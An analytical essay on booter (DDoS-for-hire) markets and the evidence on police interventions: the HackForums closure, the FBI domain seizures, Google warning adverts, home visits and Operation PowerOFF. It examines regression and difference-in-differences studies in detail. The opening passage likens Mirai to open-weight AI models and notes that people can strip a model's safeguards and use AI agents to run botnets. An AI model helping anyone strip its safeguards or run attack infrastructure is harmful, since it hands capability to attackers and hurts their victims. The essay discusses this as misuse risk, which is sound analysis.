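Mirai's release most resembles that of an open-weight model in that nobody can take it back. Its three makers pleaded guilty, but by then other people had copies of the code, and in early 2025 Cloudflare still ranked Mirai traffic third among the types of network-layer attack it saw. The makers had written in a list of networks to avoid, including the U.S. Department of Defense's, but a later operator deleted the department from the list. Someone who downloads a model can likewise try to remove its safeguards.

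Defenders benefited from the release too. Antonakakis and colleagues built their measurements on the published code, and Griffioen used a flaw in it to work out exactly when each device was infected. Security researchers can study an open-weight model in a similar way, although finding a model's weaknesses doesn't necessarily help stop people from misusing it.

An AI model can help someone run a botnet in ways that Mirai's instructions could not. It can answer questions and work out why a server has stopped responding, and one that works as an agent may be able to do much of the setup and upkeep itself. Mirai had few operators partly because that work was tedious and fiddly, so their small number is weak evidence that a capable open-weight model would also have few malicious users.

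The limited supply of vulnerable devices constrains only some crimes. If AI helped a thousand more people run botnets that exploit the same known flaws, they would mostly take devices from one another, but the supply would grow if AI helped them find new flaws, as it did in November 2016 and again this year. Many other crimes, such as sending fraudulent emails, don't require exclusive control of anything, so one offender's success doesn't shut out others in the same way.

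The most capable open-weight models need expensive hardware, which may push AI misuse back towards the booter model. Many novices would find it easier to pay somebody who has already set up a model and removed its safeguards. The police could then trace the seller's customers, payments and servers.

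## Closing a marketplace and seizing websites, 2016 to 2018

Four weeks after Anna-senpai released Mirai's code on HackForums, the forum's administrator closed the section where booters advertised. In April 2018 police seized the largest booter, and that December the FBI seized a batch of others. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier and colleagues estimated how far attacks fell after each event and for how long. Each event made booters harder to find or use without changing the customers' own skills, so the estimates roughly measure how much attacking depends on easy access.

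### The marketplace and the websites

HackForums is a large English-language hacking forum. Krebs on Security (2016) described its "Server Stress Testing" section as perhaps the busiest place online to compare and buy booter subscriptions. Jesse LaBrocca, the administrator, closed the section on 28 October 2016, a week after the attack on Dyn, and banned adverts for booters. He wrote in a post quoted by Computerworld, "I do need to make sure that we continue to exist". According to Collier and colleagues, a phone call with an FBI agent prompted the decision.

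The closure took away the place where customers found booters, compared them and swapped tips, but left every booter's website, servers and prices as they were. A replacement forum opened a few months later, but it had only about 800 members when it shut in April 2018. At least one booter started buying search adverts instead.

Webstresser was the biggest booter of its day, with more than 138,000 registered users according to Kopp and colleagues. On 24 April 2018 police took over its domain name and arrested its alleged administrators in Britain, Croatia, Canada and Serbia.

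The largest operation came on 19 December 2018, when the U.S. Department of Justice announced the seizure of 15 domain names and charges against three people in *Criminal Charges Filed in Los Angeles and Alaska*. Some of the names were duplicates or already dead, and seven booters went offline at once. The FBI chose the week before Christmas because it expected attacks to rise over the holidays.

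### The regression

Collier and colleagues used the Cambridge honeypot data on reflection attacks. They counted a run of packets aimed at one victim as an attack if any decoy received more than five, and treated the attack as over once no decoy had received any for 15 minutes. They analysed weekly totals because the daily counts varied too much. The analysis covers June 2016 to April 2019, when growth looked fairly steady.

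The simplest statistical model for counts, the Poisson, assumes that events are independent and that the totals vary no more than chance would produce. DDoS attacks break both assumptions, since one customer can order dozens in an evening. The researchers therefore used negative binomial regression, which allows for the extra variation. Their model is:

ln(expected attacks in week t) = a + b·t + month + Easter + d₁D₁ + d₂D₂ + d₃D₃ + d₄D₄ + d₅D₅

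Here a sets the starting level and b the weekly growth. The month term adjusts each month relative to January. Easter has its own term because its date moves and school holidays affect attack counts. Each D is a dummy variable that equals 1 during a particular run of weeks and 0 otherwise, and its coefficient d measures how far attacks departed from the usual level in those weeks.

The researchers chose the dummies by looking for periods when the counts dropped significantly below what trend and season implied, and gave each period its own D. They found five, each beginning close to an event they knew about. This is a form of interrupted time series, which compares a series after an event with what its earlier trend and seasons predict.

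The left-hand side is the logarithm of the count, so a coefficient b multiplies the count by exp(b), a proportional change of exp(b) − 1. The coefficient for the Christmas 2018 seizures is −0.393, and exp(−0.393) − 1 is about −0.32, a fall of 32 percent. The trend coefficient is 0.010, or about 1 percent growth a week. Over a year this compounds to exp(0.010 × 52) = 1.68, or 68 percent growth, with a confidence interval of 60 to 77 percent.

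The model's constant, 10.289, corresponds to about 29,000 attacks a week in June 2016. Two and a half years of growth, plus a small adjustment for December, raise that to roughly 120,000 in the last week of 2018. Multiplying by exp(−0.393) lowers it to about 83,000, so the estimated effect of the seizures that week is a shortfall of about 40,000 attacks. The seasonal terms are much smaller than the dummies. June is 13 percent below January, December is 10 percent above it, and Easter made no detectable difference.

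### Five periods of unusual decline

The table lists the five results in date order. The intervals come from converting the bounds of the coefficients. Two bounds in the paper's summary differ slightly from these, apparently because of misprints.

| Event | Date | Coefficient | Change in attacks (95% interval) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section | 28 October 2016 | −0.360 | −30% (−35 to −25) | 13 weeks |
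| vDOS sentencing | 19 December 2017 | −0.275 | −24% (−32 to −15) | 3 weeks |
| Webstresser seizure | 24 April 2018 | −0.238 | −21% (−30 to −12) | 3 weeks |
| Mirai sentencing | 26 October 2018 | −0.516 | −40% (−46 to −34) | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizures | 19 December 2018 | −0.393 | −32% (−37 to −27) | 10 weeks |

Multiplying each percentage drop by its duration gives a rough size for each effect. The HackForums dip comes to about four weeks' worth of attacks and the Christmas 2018 dip to a little over three. All five dips total less than 12 weeks' worth in a window of nearly three years, or about 8 percent of the attacks that the trend implied. The model also assumes that the effects are temporary. When a period ends, its D goes back to 0 and the estimate returns to the same rising line, so the model cannot capture a lasting change in growth.

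Collier and colleagues ran the same model on attacks against individual countries, reasoning that customers mostly attack people near them. After HackForums closed its booter section, attacks fell by 48 percent in Britain and 52 percent in France for 15 weeks, and by 30 percent in the United States for seven weeks. They did not fall in Poland. The Christmas 2018 seizures had their biggest effect in the United States, where attacks fell by 49 percent for nine weeks. They had no effect in France, perhaps because French customers had booters in their own language.

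The Webstresser seizure had no visible effect for two weeks. Attacks on the United States, France, Germany and Poland then fell by 22 to 29 percent, but attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 percent for four weeks. The researchers think these were reprisals against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. The Netherlands received only about 2 percent of attacks that year, so the reprisals would have added about 3 percent to the world total. Without the reprisals, the global fall might have been 24 percent.

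The sentencing results are the hardest to believe. In September 2018 an American court gave Mirai's three makers five years' probation, and attacks did not fall. Five weeks later a court sentenced one of them to six months' home confinement and ordered him to pay $8.6 million for attacks on Rutgers University, and the largest dip in the series began. In the vDOS case, a British court gave a 19-year-old a suspended sentence, after which attacks fell by 37 percent in Russia and 30 percent in France but by only 4 percent in the United States and Germany. Yet attacks did not fall in April 2017, when another British teenager received two years in custody for running a booter that reportedly launched 1.7 million attacks.

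Two of the six sentencing dates in the window coincide with dips. Collier and colleagues conclude that publicity about court cases has no consistent effect, and they attribute the Mirai dip to "other actions" as well as the sentence. They also cite the sociologist Isak Ladegaard, who found that revenue in online drug markets rose after heavily publicised sentences. The largest fall in the table therefore has no convincing cause, which is a reason for caution about the other four.

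### Why closing shopfronts might work

Collier and colleagues attribute the HackForums and Christmas 2018 dips to working booters becoming hard to find. Booters had advertised on the forum, and customers had reassured each other there that booting was normal. In December 2018, someone looking for a booter might have landed on an FBI notice, or read the news and decided against it. Some customers who did find another booter would have had poor service, because small booters could not handle a sudden increase in customers.

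The researchers had collected self-reported counts from about 150 booters every week since November 2017, so they could track individual services. Three large booters led the market before the Christmas seizures, and the FBI closed two of them. The third ended up with about 60 percent of the market. Some small booters also gained customers, and a few new ones opened but closed within weeks. The total count stayed below its earlier trend until March 2019, when one of the seized booters came back under a similar name.

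Displacement, the movement of customers to other services, was therefore incomplete. If everyone had moved, the survivors' gains would have matched the losses. However, the researchers searched for new booters only occasionally, so they could have missed attacks by services they had not yet found. From March 2019 the self-reported totals grew again while the honeypot counts stayed fairly flat. The researchers think that booters were switching from reflection to botnets, which the honeypots cannot detect. If the switch began earlier, part of the honeypot decline that winter came from the change of method rather than from fewer attacks.

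They also argue that concentration made the market fragile, and they expected a seizure of the surviving booter to be especially disruptive because so many customers now depended on it.

The HackForums result is more surprising for anyone interested in skill barriers. The closure took the authorities a phone call and disabled no booters, yet its estimated total effect was larger than that of an international operation with arrests. Even unskilled customers have to know that booters exist, where to find them and which ones work, and a fair number seem to have learned this from one forum.

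### Finding the dips first

Collier and colleagues picked out the dips in attacks first and then matched them to events. The p-values, all below 0.001, are therefore less impressive than they look, because weeks chosen for being low will test as unusually low. The tests show that attacks dropped below trend in those weeks, but not what caused the drops.

The five matches are unlikely to be luck if the researchers fixed the dips' starting dates without looking at the dates of the events. Their timeline has twelve dated arrests, seizures, closures and sentences inside the window. If a dip counts as a match when it starts within two weeks after one of these events, about one week in six would qualify, and the chance that five randomly placed dips would all match is about one in 8,000. But Vu and colleagues, a later team that includes all four researchers, describe choosing each period partly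 from knowledge of the events and partly by trying different start and end dates.

Other events overlapped with the ones in the table. In the weeks before HackForums closed its booter section, police had arrested the alleged operators of vDOS and Lizard Stresser. During the sixth week of the dip, between 5 and 9 December 2016, police in 13 countries acted against booter customers, arresting 34 people and cautioning 101. The closure might explain the first weeks of the dip, and the arrests might explain the rest. The vDOS dip began around the time British police started running warning adverts.

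Christmas is a bigger problem because each of the three Christmases in the window falls inside one of the five dips. December 2016 is entirely within the HackForums period, and most of December 2018 is within the Mirai period. The only December days outside every dip are the first 18 of 2017. The model therefore has almost no data on an ordinary Christmas, and its estimate of the effect of the latest police or court action would include any regular holiday decline. The honeypots also recorded the Christmases of 2014 and 2015, but these fall outside the window.

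Vu and colleagues later applied the same kind of regression to Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. In the Cambridge honeypots the coefficient was −0.459, a fall of 37 percent, larger than the 32 percent for the FBI seizures but with a very wide interval (4 to 58 percent). UDP attacks, the category that includes most reflection, also fell significantly, by 18 percent, in records from the security company NETSCOUT. A second honeypot network and the booters' own counts showed no significant change. So attacks often dip at Christmas, but not reliably. The Christmas 2018 dip lasted ten weeks, longer than a holiday, though Vu and colleagues found that attacks recovered that year after about six.

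The steady trend is also an assumption. The Mirai and Christmas 2018 periods run together, so the counts were below the trend line for 18 consecutive weeks, from late October 2018 to the end of February 2019, and the window ends soon afterwards. Growth may have stalled that autumn, in which case a line that keeps rising by 1 percent a week would produce a shortfall even if the FBI had done nothing.

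The HackForums estimate has a milder version of the same weakness. Counts stayed flat throughout 2016 in five of the main countries. Flat counts would have averaged about 16 percent below a line rising by 1 percent a week from that summer's level. This gap could explain about half of the 30 percent fall, but hardly the falls of around 50 percent in Britain and France. The dip also began eight weeks before Christmas. Of the five estimates, this one seems most likely to reflect a real effect, though perhaps a smaller one than estimated.

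An undated article from Information Security Buzz fits poorly with a 13-week dip. It describes a security provider that saw fewer attacks in November 2016 and then nearly twice as many in December. It also reports that Richard Clayton, who later co-wrote the regression study, saw no real difference from a few months before. The article is second-hand, and the provider saw only attacks on its own customers. Clayton's remark could also be consistent with the regression, because the number of attacks can match its summer level and still be well below a rising trend.

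### Traffic seen from an internet exchange

Kopp and colleagues found no significant fall in attacks on victims after the same Christmas 2018 seizures. They used a different kind of data, traffic records from two internet providers and an internet exchange point, a site where networks pass traffic to each other. The records covered 122 days from the end of September 2018. The researchers compared the daily average for the 30 days before 19 December with the average for the 30 days after it, then did the same with 40 days.

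Traffic to the reflectors dropped sharply. At the exchange, requests to memcached servers (data stores that attackers abuse because their replies are enormous) fell to between 23 and 28 percent of their earlier level. At one of the providers, requests to time servers fell to between 27 and 40 percent of their earlier level. But traffic from reflectors to victims did not fall significantly, and neither did the number of systems under attack from time servers.

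The researchers attribute this to the FBI having seized only the front end, which left the reflectors online for other people to use. One of the booters they had bought attacks from was back within three days, at a domain registered in June, and the old login details still worked. A later summary of the work, APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), is slightly more cautious and describes the reflectors as "probably" still online.

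This explains how attacks could have continued, but not why the requests fell so much. If other attackers had immediately started using the reflectors, the requests should have recovered too. Some of the lost traffic may have been scanning, since operators constantly test reflectors, and Kopp and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate scans from attack requests. Routing may also have contributed. A booter sends its requests from a handful of rented servers, so if one operator stopped, most of the requests crossing a particular exchange could disappear, while replies to other people's requests kept arriving from hundreds of reflectors along many routes. The study tested neither explanation.

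Collier and colleagues replied briefly in a paper for the same conference. They suggested that Kopp and colleagues had found a smaller reduction because their study covered only October to January and so ignored seasonal effects. This understates the disagreement, since Kopp and colleagues had found no significant reduction in attacks on victims.

Their own table suggests a better answer, which is that a simple before-and-after comparison of the honeypot data would have shown no fall either. Both of Kopp and colleagues' "before" periods lie entirely within the eight weeks of the Mirai dip, when honeypot counts were already 40 percent below trend. After the seizures the counts were 32 percent below trend, so relative to the trend they had risen by about 13 percent (exp(0.516 − 0.393) = 1.13).

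So the two results may be compatible, but that does not strengthen the case that the seizures worked. The 32 percent fall is measured against a scenario in which the Mirai dip ended by itself in the same week that the FBI acted. For anyone who doubts that timing, 32 percent is an upper limit, and the best evidence that the seizures had an effect is then the self-reported data, in which two of the three largest booters stopped and the total dropped immediately.

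The victim count would also have hidden a real decline for two reasons. First, it covered only attacks that used time servers, while Collier and colleagues found that the Christmas fall was mostly in attacks that used directory servers, with a smaller drop in those that used domain name servers. Second, it included only attacks above 1 gigabit per second from more than ten reflectors. The basic booter attacks that Kopp and colleagues bought averaged 1.4 gigabits per second, but in their time-server tests only 19 percent of the traffic arrived through the exchange's shared connections. An ordinary booter attack could therefore have measured less than 0.3 gigabits per second there and been left out of the count.

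### Two partial views

The honeypots also miss some attacks. Collier and colleagues relied on an earlier analysis, which estimated that the honeypots recorded 85 to 97 percent of most kinds of reflection attack. Nawrocki, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *The Far Side of DNS Amplification*, compared data from the same honeypots with traffic at a European internet exchange over three months in 2019, looking only at attacks that used domain name servers. The exchange data contained about 25,700 attacks and the honeypot data about 31,000, but only 1,100 appeared in both. A single attacker, or group sharing one set of tools, was responsible for 59 percent of the attacks at the exchange and hardly appeared in the honeypot data.

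Some of the mismatch arises because the exchange recorded only one packet in 16,000 and so missed many small attacks. In *DDoS Never Dies?*, Kopp, Dietzel and Hohlfeld (2021) similarly found that a commercial honeypot network had picked up only 8 percent of the attacks they saw at an exchange, and that that exchange's data included less than 1 percent of the honeypots' targets.

Each team may have been right about the attacks it could see. Honeypots detect small attacks well, including the cheap ones that booter customers order, while exchange records are better at capturing large attacks, some of them launched by people who know how to avoid honeypots. The seizures could have reduced the small attacks without affecting the large ones. Neither team applied its method to the other's data, so this remains a guess.

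Members of both teams later worked together on *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024), which compared ten sets of attack data from universities and security companies and found more differences than similarities. No two of the five series on reflection attacks moved together for the whole period. The study could not settle what happened at Christmas 2018 because its data start in January 2019, two weeks after the seizures.

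## Warning adverts aimed at would-be attackers

Closing a forum or seizing a website makes booters harder to reach. Deterrence messaging instead tells potential offenders, through adverts, letters or visits, that an act is illegal and policed. In the winter of 2017–18, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) began showing a warning advert to young people in Britain who searched Google for a booter. Such messages don't make attacking any harder, so if they work, something besides skill and access affects how many people attack.

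### The British campaign

The adverts ran from late December 2017 to June 2018. Google showed them to users aged 16 to 24 on British internet addresses who searched for booter-related terms (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021, *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*). Searches that triggered them included "how do I DDoS" and "is hacking wrong". The adverts carried the NCA's name, used short messages such as "DDoS is illegal", and linked to articles on gaming websites. Psychologists helped to design them. The 2021 paper followed up *Booting the Booters* and added interviews with police and booter operators.

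In January 2018 the adverts appeared about 12,700 times and drew 517 clicks, according to figures cited in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023). Google charges advertisers by the click, typically $1 to $3 for terms like these, which fits the 2021 follow-up's statement that the whole campaign cost a few thousand pounds. An NCA officer told the researchers that the adverts were meant to put the police at the top of the page when someone first formed the intention to attack, so a click wasn't essential.

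Collier and colleagues compared honeypot counts of attacks on Britain and the United States, rescaling both series so that June 2016 equals 100. The slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 during 2017 to −0.1 during the adverts, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. The British slope therefore fell by 4.8 relative to the American one.

The slopes appear to be in index points per week. If so, the index of British attacks stood at roughly 270 in December 2017 and would have reached about 350 by the end of June at the old rate. Instead it stayed flat, ending about a quarter below that projection. Averaged over the six months, the shortfall is about 14 percent, or three and a half weeks' worth of British attacks. The FBI's Christmas 2018 seizures appear to have cut attacks worldwide by a similar proportion.

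A campaign this small could plausibly have had this effect. Britain was receiving roughly 5,000 recorded attacks a week, so the shortfall comes to about 20,000 attacks. The median attacker in the leaked booter databases launched 17, so dissuading about 1,200 typical attackers would account for it. At January's rate, the adverts would have appeared about 76,000 times over the six months and drawn about 3,000 clicks.

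### Newcomers and what they believed

British attacks levelled off but did not fall. Collier and colleagues infer from this that the adverts kept new users out and that newcomers had been driving the growth. Existing customers already have an account and little reason to search for a booter, so they would seldom have seen the warning. The operators interviewed for the 2021 follow-up described high customer turnover, with most customers buying a few attacks and leaving.

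High customer turnover makes a plateau in attacks harder to explain. If customers soon leave and the adverts had stopped all newcomers, attacks would have fallen steeply. A flat line implies that the adverts only stopped recruitment from growing, and that enough newcomers still arrived to replace those who quit. Some existing customers probably saw the adverts too, because booters often close and their customers then have to search for another. It is reasonable to think the adverts worked by deterring new users, but attack counts alone can't confirm it, and nobody has published counts of new British accounts for those months.

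The researchers also argue that the adverts didn't work through fear of punishment. In chat channels, booter users assured each other that the FBI wasn't interested in them. The researchers found no discussion of court sentences there, and the length of a sentence made no difference to its apparent effect on attacks. But users did share a belief that booting is harmless and effectively legal. A police advert contradicts that belief when newcomers have just become curious and may not yet know anyone who holds it. Booting also has little prestige. "Even people running booter services think that booting is lame", said Daniel Thomas, one of the researchers, in comments published by Professional Security.

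This explanation fits the data, but so does fear of getting caught. An advert from a police agency saying that booting is illegal corrects a mistaken belief and also suggests that the police are watching. The NCA officer wanted to undermine the idea that the police aren't interested, which is a belief about risk. One former operator, who had quit after an email from American law enforcement, said that learning you're being watched "scares you", especially when you are young. The campaign had no version that stated the law without showing police involvement, so its results cannot separate the two explanations.

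### How far the British comparison can be trusted

Only one country ran adverts, and it was not chosen at random. The researchers report the four slopes without margins of error. Britain's attack counts had moved closely with those of the United States, France, Germany and Poland, which makes the divergence more striking, but countries' attack counts also diverge without any campaign. For example, in the paper's February snapshots, France received about three-quarters as many attacks as the United States in 2016 and about a ninth as many in 2018.

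The choice of period seems to make little difference to the result. The 2021 follow-up measured the earlier British trend from July 2016 instead of January 2017 and found that the slope fell from 2.9 to 0.1. However, it used the same honeypot data, so it is more a check on the arithmetic than a replication.

A change in attack methods might explain part of the plateau. In most countries, growth in 2017 and 2018 came largely from reflection attacks that used directory servers. Attacks on Britain had used that method almost exclusively since mid-2017, so Britain may have finished the switch earlier. The researchers did not test this. An earlier switch would explain a slowdown in late 2017, but not why growth returned the following August.

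A bigger difficulty is that honeypots record the victim's country, while Google targeted the adverts by the searcher's country. Collier, Thomas and colleagues argue that the two usually match because games tend to pair players from the same country. The only figures come from the leaked database of one booter, in which 731 of 1,521 attacks on the Netherlands (48 percent) came from inside the country. Moneva and Leukfeldt find that share reassuring, but it makes the British result harder to explain. If half the attacks on Britain came from abroad and kept growing, attacks by British customers must have fallen by about a third to keep the total flat. The adverts would then have done far more than stop growth, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they affected only newcomers. This problem would not arise if nearly all attacks on Britain were domestic.

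British attacks stayed flat for two months after the adverts stopped, then spiked in August 2018 and began to climb. The return to growth is what one would expect if the adverts had been holding it back, and it makes a permanent change in British gaming culture unlikely. The delay has no obvious explanation, though summer is usually a quiet season. Collier and colleagues call the reduction "clear and lasting", but by their own account it lasted seven or eight months. If the adverts worked, they had to keep running to reach each new group of teenagers.

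Moneva and Leukfeldt point out that the NCA was also visiting young suspects at home and running workshops for them, so the adverts may not be the only reason British growth paused. The timing makes this objection weaker. The large rounds of visits and letters to customers of Webstresser, the booter that police closed in April 2018, began that December, after British growth had resumed. The earliest workshops covered by a later survey took place in March 2018, and only 32 people from the first 15 months of workshops received the survey, which seems too few to flatten a national trend.

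### Which warnings people click

The Dutch police ran their own adverts in 2021 and tested the wording. *Alerting consciences to reduce cybercrime* (Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon, 2022) reports 14 weeks of results. The police, games companies and researchers chose 123 search terms, and Google rotated four adverts among the people who searched for them. The control was a translation of the British legal warning. The table covers only appearances at the top of the search results.

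| Type of advert | Headline, in translation | Times shown | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | DDoS ruins it for everyone | 19,678 | 9.3% |
| Legal warning (control) | A DDoS attack is illegal | 15,484 | 7.6% |
| Informative | Do you want to DDoS a game? | 12,527 | 7.0% |
| Redirecting | Play fair; losers do DDoS | 8,414 | 5.4% |

The social advert drew significantly more clicks than the legal warning, and the redirecting advert drew significantly fewer. The informative advert drew about as many clicks as the control. Google's rotation of the adverts was uneven and not truly random, so something other than the wording may have contributed to the differences.

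People who clicked saw one of two web pages, one fronted by a police officer and the other by the head of an e-sports company. The choice of page made no difference, because about 85 percent of visitors left at once and the rest stayed for about 17 seconds on average. Any effect must therefore have come mostly from the advert itself. At around €2 a click, the police paid about €13 for each visitor who stayed.

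The study measured clicks rather than attacks, so it would count a teenager who read "A DDoS attack is illegal" and closed the browser as a failure, and an annoyed gamer who clicked on "DDoS ruins it for everyone" as a success. Some people in the audience had no interest in attacking anyone. Searches jumped on 22 March 2021, when a large attack hit the Netherlands, presumably because people were looking up the news.

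Researchers have also run randomised experiments with warnings against other offences. Several put warning banners on decoy computers that hackers broke into. The banners did not reduce first or repeat intrusions, but in some experiments they made intrusions shorter. Critics argue that many of the intruders were automated programs, which cannot understand a warning. Warnings seem to have worked better on people looking for "barely legal" pornography, as some halved the number who went on to visit such a site. That experiment is closer to the booter adverts because it warned curious people just before a first visit.

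### Seven campaigns in six countries

Moneva and Leukfeldt then tested whether adverts reduce attacks. They studied two campaigns in the Netherlands in 2021 and a third that ran in several countries from 23 December 2021 to the end of March 2022. The third campaign also covered hacking and spying software. In Norway it ended early because Google suspended the police's account for allegedly breaking its advertising rules.

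They used the same Cambridge honeypots as the British study, with just over two million attacks on 12 countries. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a country that ran adverts with the change over the same weeks in countries that did not. In simplified form, the model is:

ln(attacks in country c, week t) = country effect + week effect + β·(adverts running in c at t)

The country effect absorbs permanent differences between countries, and the week effect absorbs anything that affects all of them at once, such as Christmas. β is the estimated effect of the adverts. The method assumes that the countries would have followed parallel trends without the adverts. To check this, the researchers pretended that each campaign had started earlier and dropped comparison countries until the fake campaign showed no effect.

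The table gives the results as percentage changes. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors and allow for the small number of countries in each comparison.

| Campaign | Change in attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, January–April 2021 | +6% | −24% to +46% |
| Netherlands, August–December 2021 | +30% | +4% to +61% |
| Denmark, winter 2021–22 | −27% | −52% to +12% |
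| Finland, winter 2021–22 | +14% | −41% to +121% |
| Norway, winter 2021–22 | −7% | −53% to +81% |
| Portugal, winter 2021–22 | −36% | −55% to −10% |
| Sweden, winter 2021–22 | +3% | −31% to +55% |

Four estimates are positive and three negative, and the two significant ones have opposite signs. Moneva and Leukfeldt conclude that the police should not justify such campaigns solely by a reduction in attacks.

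The intervals are too wide to show that adverts don't work. An average fall of 14 percent, roughly the size of the British effect, would not have been detectable in any of these comparisons. If half of all attacks come from abroad, even a large drop among local customers would mean a much smaller drop in the total. The move to botnets had probably also made the honeypots a less reliable measure of booter activity by 2021.

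The significant results are fragile too. The second Dutch campaign started only four months after the first ended, so the comparison period was short and may have been affected by the first campaign. For Portugal, a version of the model that compared each week with the last week before the adverts showed increases in most weeks. The researchers attribute this to an unusually low starting week, but it means the result depends on the baseline.

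The British finding concerned the trend in attacks more than their level, and on trend the later study gives slightly more support for adverts. The researchers fitted straight lines to the weekly estimates before and during each campaign. In every case the trend stayed the same or turned downward, including in Sweden, where it had been rising. But those lines were fitted to only 10 to 17 weeks of noisy estimates. The later campaigns were also not exact repeats of the British one, because they mixed legal and social messages, whereas all the British adverts were legal warnings.

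I still think a modest effect is more likely than none, given the timing of the British plateau and the little harm in being wrong, but the evidence is weak. More recent work hasn't isolated the effect of the adverts. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, the police operations that began in December 2022 combined website seizures with messages on forums and chat channels and with decoy sites, so any fall in attacks has several possible causes.

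### Visits, letters and workshops

British police also warn individuals directly. In a home visit, officers discuss the suspected activity, the law and legal uses for the person's skills, and mention that they could seize computers. A cease-and-desist letter asks the person to stop and warns of prosecution. The workshops are voluntary, last a day and are run with security companies. Parents or guardians must attend with younger participants.

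Bada, Hutchings and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention*, surveyed people who had received at least one police intervention, such as a visit, letter or workshop, between March 2018 and January 2020. The NCA forwarded 182 invitations, and 23 people responded. They reported less offending after the police contact than before it. The workshops did no better than visits and letters at reducing offending, although participants valued the career advice. People who thought they were likely to be caught, or expected a severe punishment, did not report less offending than others.

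That last result is consistent with the idea that adverts work by changing beliefs about legality and harm, but 23 answers can't rule out a moderate deterrent effect. The survey also can't separate the effect of police contact from that of ageing, because everyone in it had received some contact and teenagers often stop offending as they grow older. People who had continued to offend had good reason to ignore a letter sent through the NCA, even one promising anonymity. Only 12 of the 137 invited Webstresser customers replied, so the survey provides especially little evidence about booter users.

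Bada and colleagues recommend a randomised trial and list ways crime prevention has backfired elsewhere. A warning can make an act more tempting or make police attention a source of pride. A programme can draw in people who would never have offended, or leave them with a label that makes offending more likely. This could happen with booters too, because the people police visited after the Lizard Stresser leak had only registered on the site, which Collier and colleagues note is not an offence in Britain.

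### Objections to police advertising

Critics object first to the profiling of young people. Techdirt's *Criminalizing Teens' Google Searches Is Just How The UK's Anti-Cybercrime Programs Roll* (2021) describes the combination of targeted adverts and "pre-crime snooping on minors". It quotes a Scottish Centre for Crime and Justice Research report saying that the adverts were for gamers aged 14 to 20 and that the NCA refined them using data from its operational work. Krebs on Security (2020) gives a different range, saying that by 2020 the NCA was aiming at males aged 13 to 22.

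Defenders of the adverts can answer that police don't need to know who made a search to show an advert in response to it. An advert also creates no criminal record, unlike an arrest. The Dutch police could not single out children, because Google puts minors in the same "unknown" age group as adults who haven't given their age. But the Dutch researchers tracked, in aggregate, how far visitors scrolled on the linked pages and which videos they played. They collected this data for a study, though a police force could collect the same information for other reasons.

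The adverts also raise a problem of accountability. The 2021 follow-up traces the method to Prevent, Britain's contested programme against radicalisation, and warns that the potential harms are largely unknown. Bada and colleagues stress that the NCA's crime-prevention work is distinct from the legal duty to report signs of extremism, which carries the same name. That legal distinction does not settle who checks what the police tell teenagers and which teenagers they tell. The University of Cambridge (2019) raised the need for accountability when it announced the original findings, and added that the FBI and NCA were already using them. Google also has a say in which adverts run. It stopped the Norwegian adverts and had earlier sold search adverts to a booter.

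Police adverts might also make booters better known. The usual reply, that only people already searching for booters see the adverts, was mostly true of the small 2018 campaign, but the 2020 campaign was much larger. It reportedly produced 5.32 million views and more than 57,000 clicks in just over two weeks, which is hundreds of times as many views per day as in January 2018 and probably more views than there are males aged 13 to 22 in Britain. The share of views that led to a click fell from about 4 percent to 1 percent, which suggests that many viewers had no particular interest in booters.

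There is little sign that seeing these adverts turns people into attackers. The 30 percent rise during the second Dutch campaign is the only significant result suggesting that it does, and the first Dutch campaign, which had the same purpose, produced no clear rise. Still, the risk grows as the search terms get broader, while the people worth dissuading are still the few looking for a booter. A small campaign with narrow search terms is therefore cheaper and easier to justify.

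## The seizures since 2022 and the police-run decoy sites

Since December 2022, police in several countries have combined tactics that earlier operations mostly tried separately. They have seized websites, arrested operators, bought search adverts, posted warnings on forums and run decoy sites, which look like booters but belong to the police. The campaign, called Operation PowerOFF, is still running. Vu and colleagues measured its first two waves of seizures using more kinds of data than earlier studies. Some of them had contributed to the campaign by tracking, testing and ranking booters every week so that the police could target the busiest, but they are still fairly sceptical about its results.

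### Two waves of seizures

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 of the largest booters. Prosecutors charged six people in the United States, and British police arrested an 18-year-old in Devon. The FBI left one prominent booter alone because its attacks had not worked in the researchers' tests, and another because both its hosting and its domain name were outside the United States. The seized names were easy to take because operators had registered 43 of the 49 with American companies.

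In a talk soon afterwards, Richard Clayton and John Kristoff, two of Vu's coauthors, said that 54 of 108 booters had gone offline. That is six more than the FBI seized, presumably because some small booters had been reselling the capacity of bigger ones.

Twenty-five of the 48 seized booters (52 percent) came back, half within 19 hours. The mean was 66 hours because a few took much longer. Most returned under almost the same domain name with a different ending. Some operators had spare domains ready, but many bought one only after the seizure. They typically wiped their logs, asked customers to register again and added free days to subscriptions to make up for the downtime. Of the 23 booters that didn't return, 21 went quiet, and the operators of the other two openly gave up and advertised their source code or looked for freelance programming work.

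In the second wave, on 5 May 2023, police seized 13 domain names from 11 booters. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours. That result is much weaker than the first wave's, but the two are hard to compare because nine of the 11 had already lost a domain in December and come back, so the police were mostly seizing the sites of people who had shown that they would not quit. Those nine had also become quicker, with a median of one hour between registering a new name and having a working site on it. American companies now held only nine of the 13 seized names.

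Most visitors did not return when the seized sites came back online. Vu and colleagues used traffic estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics company, and found that the seized sites had drawn a combined 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. The revived sites levelled off at about 5,000 a day after two weeks. Vu and colleagues describe the loss as 80 to 90 percent, although their rounded figures imply closer to 75 to 80. The addresses that booters adopted after the second wave attracted almost no visitors.

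Customers tried to get back in. On the day of the first wave, the average visitor to a seized site appeared to switch browsers during the session, perhaps to check whether their own computer was at fault. Over the next two months, messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300.

### How far attacks fell

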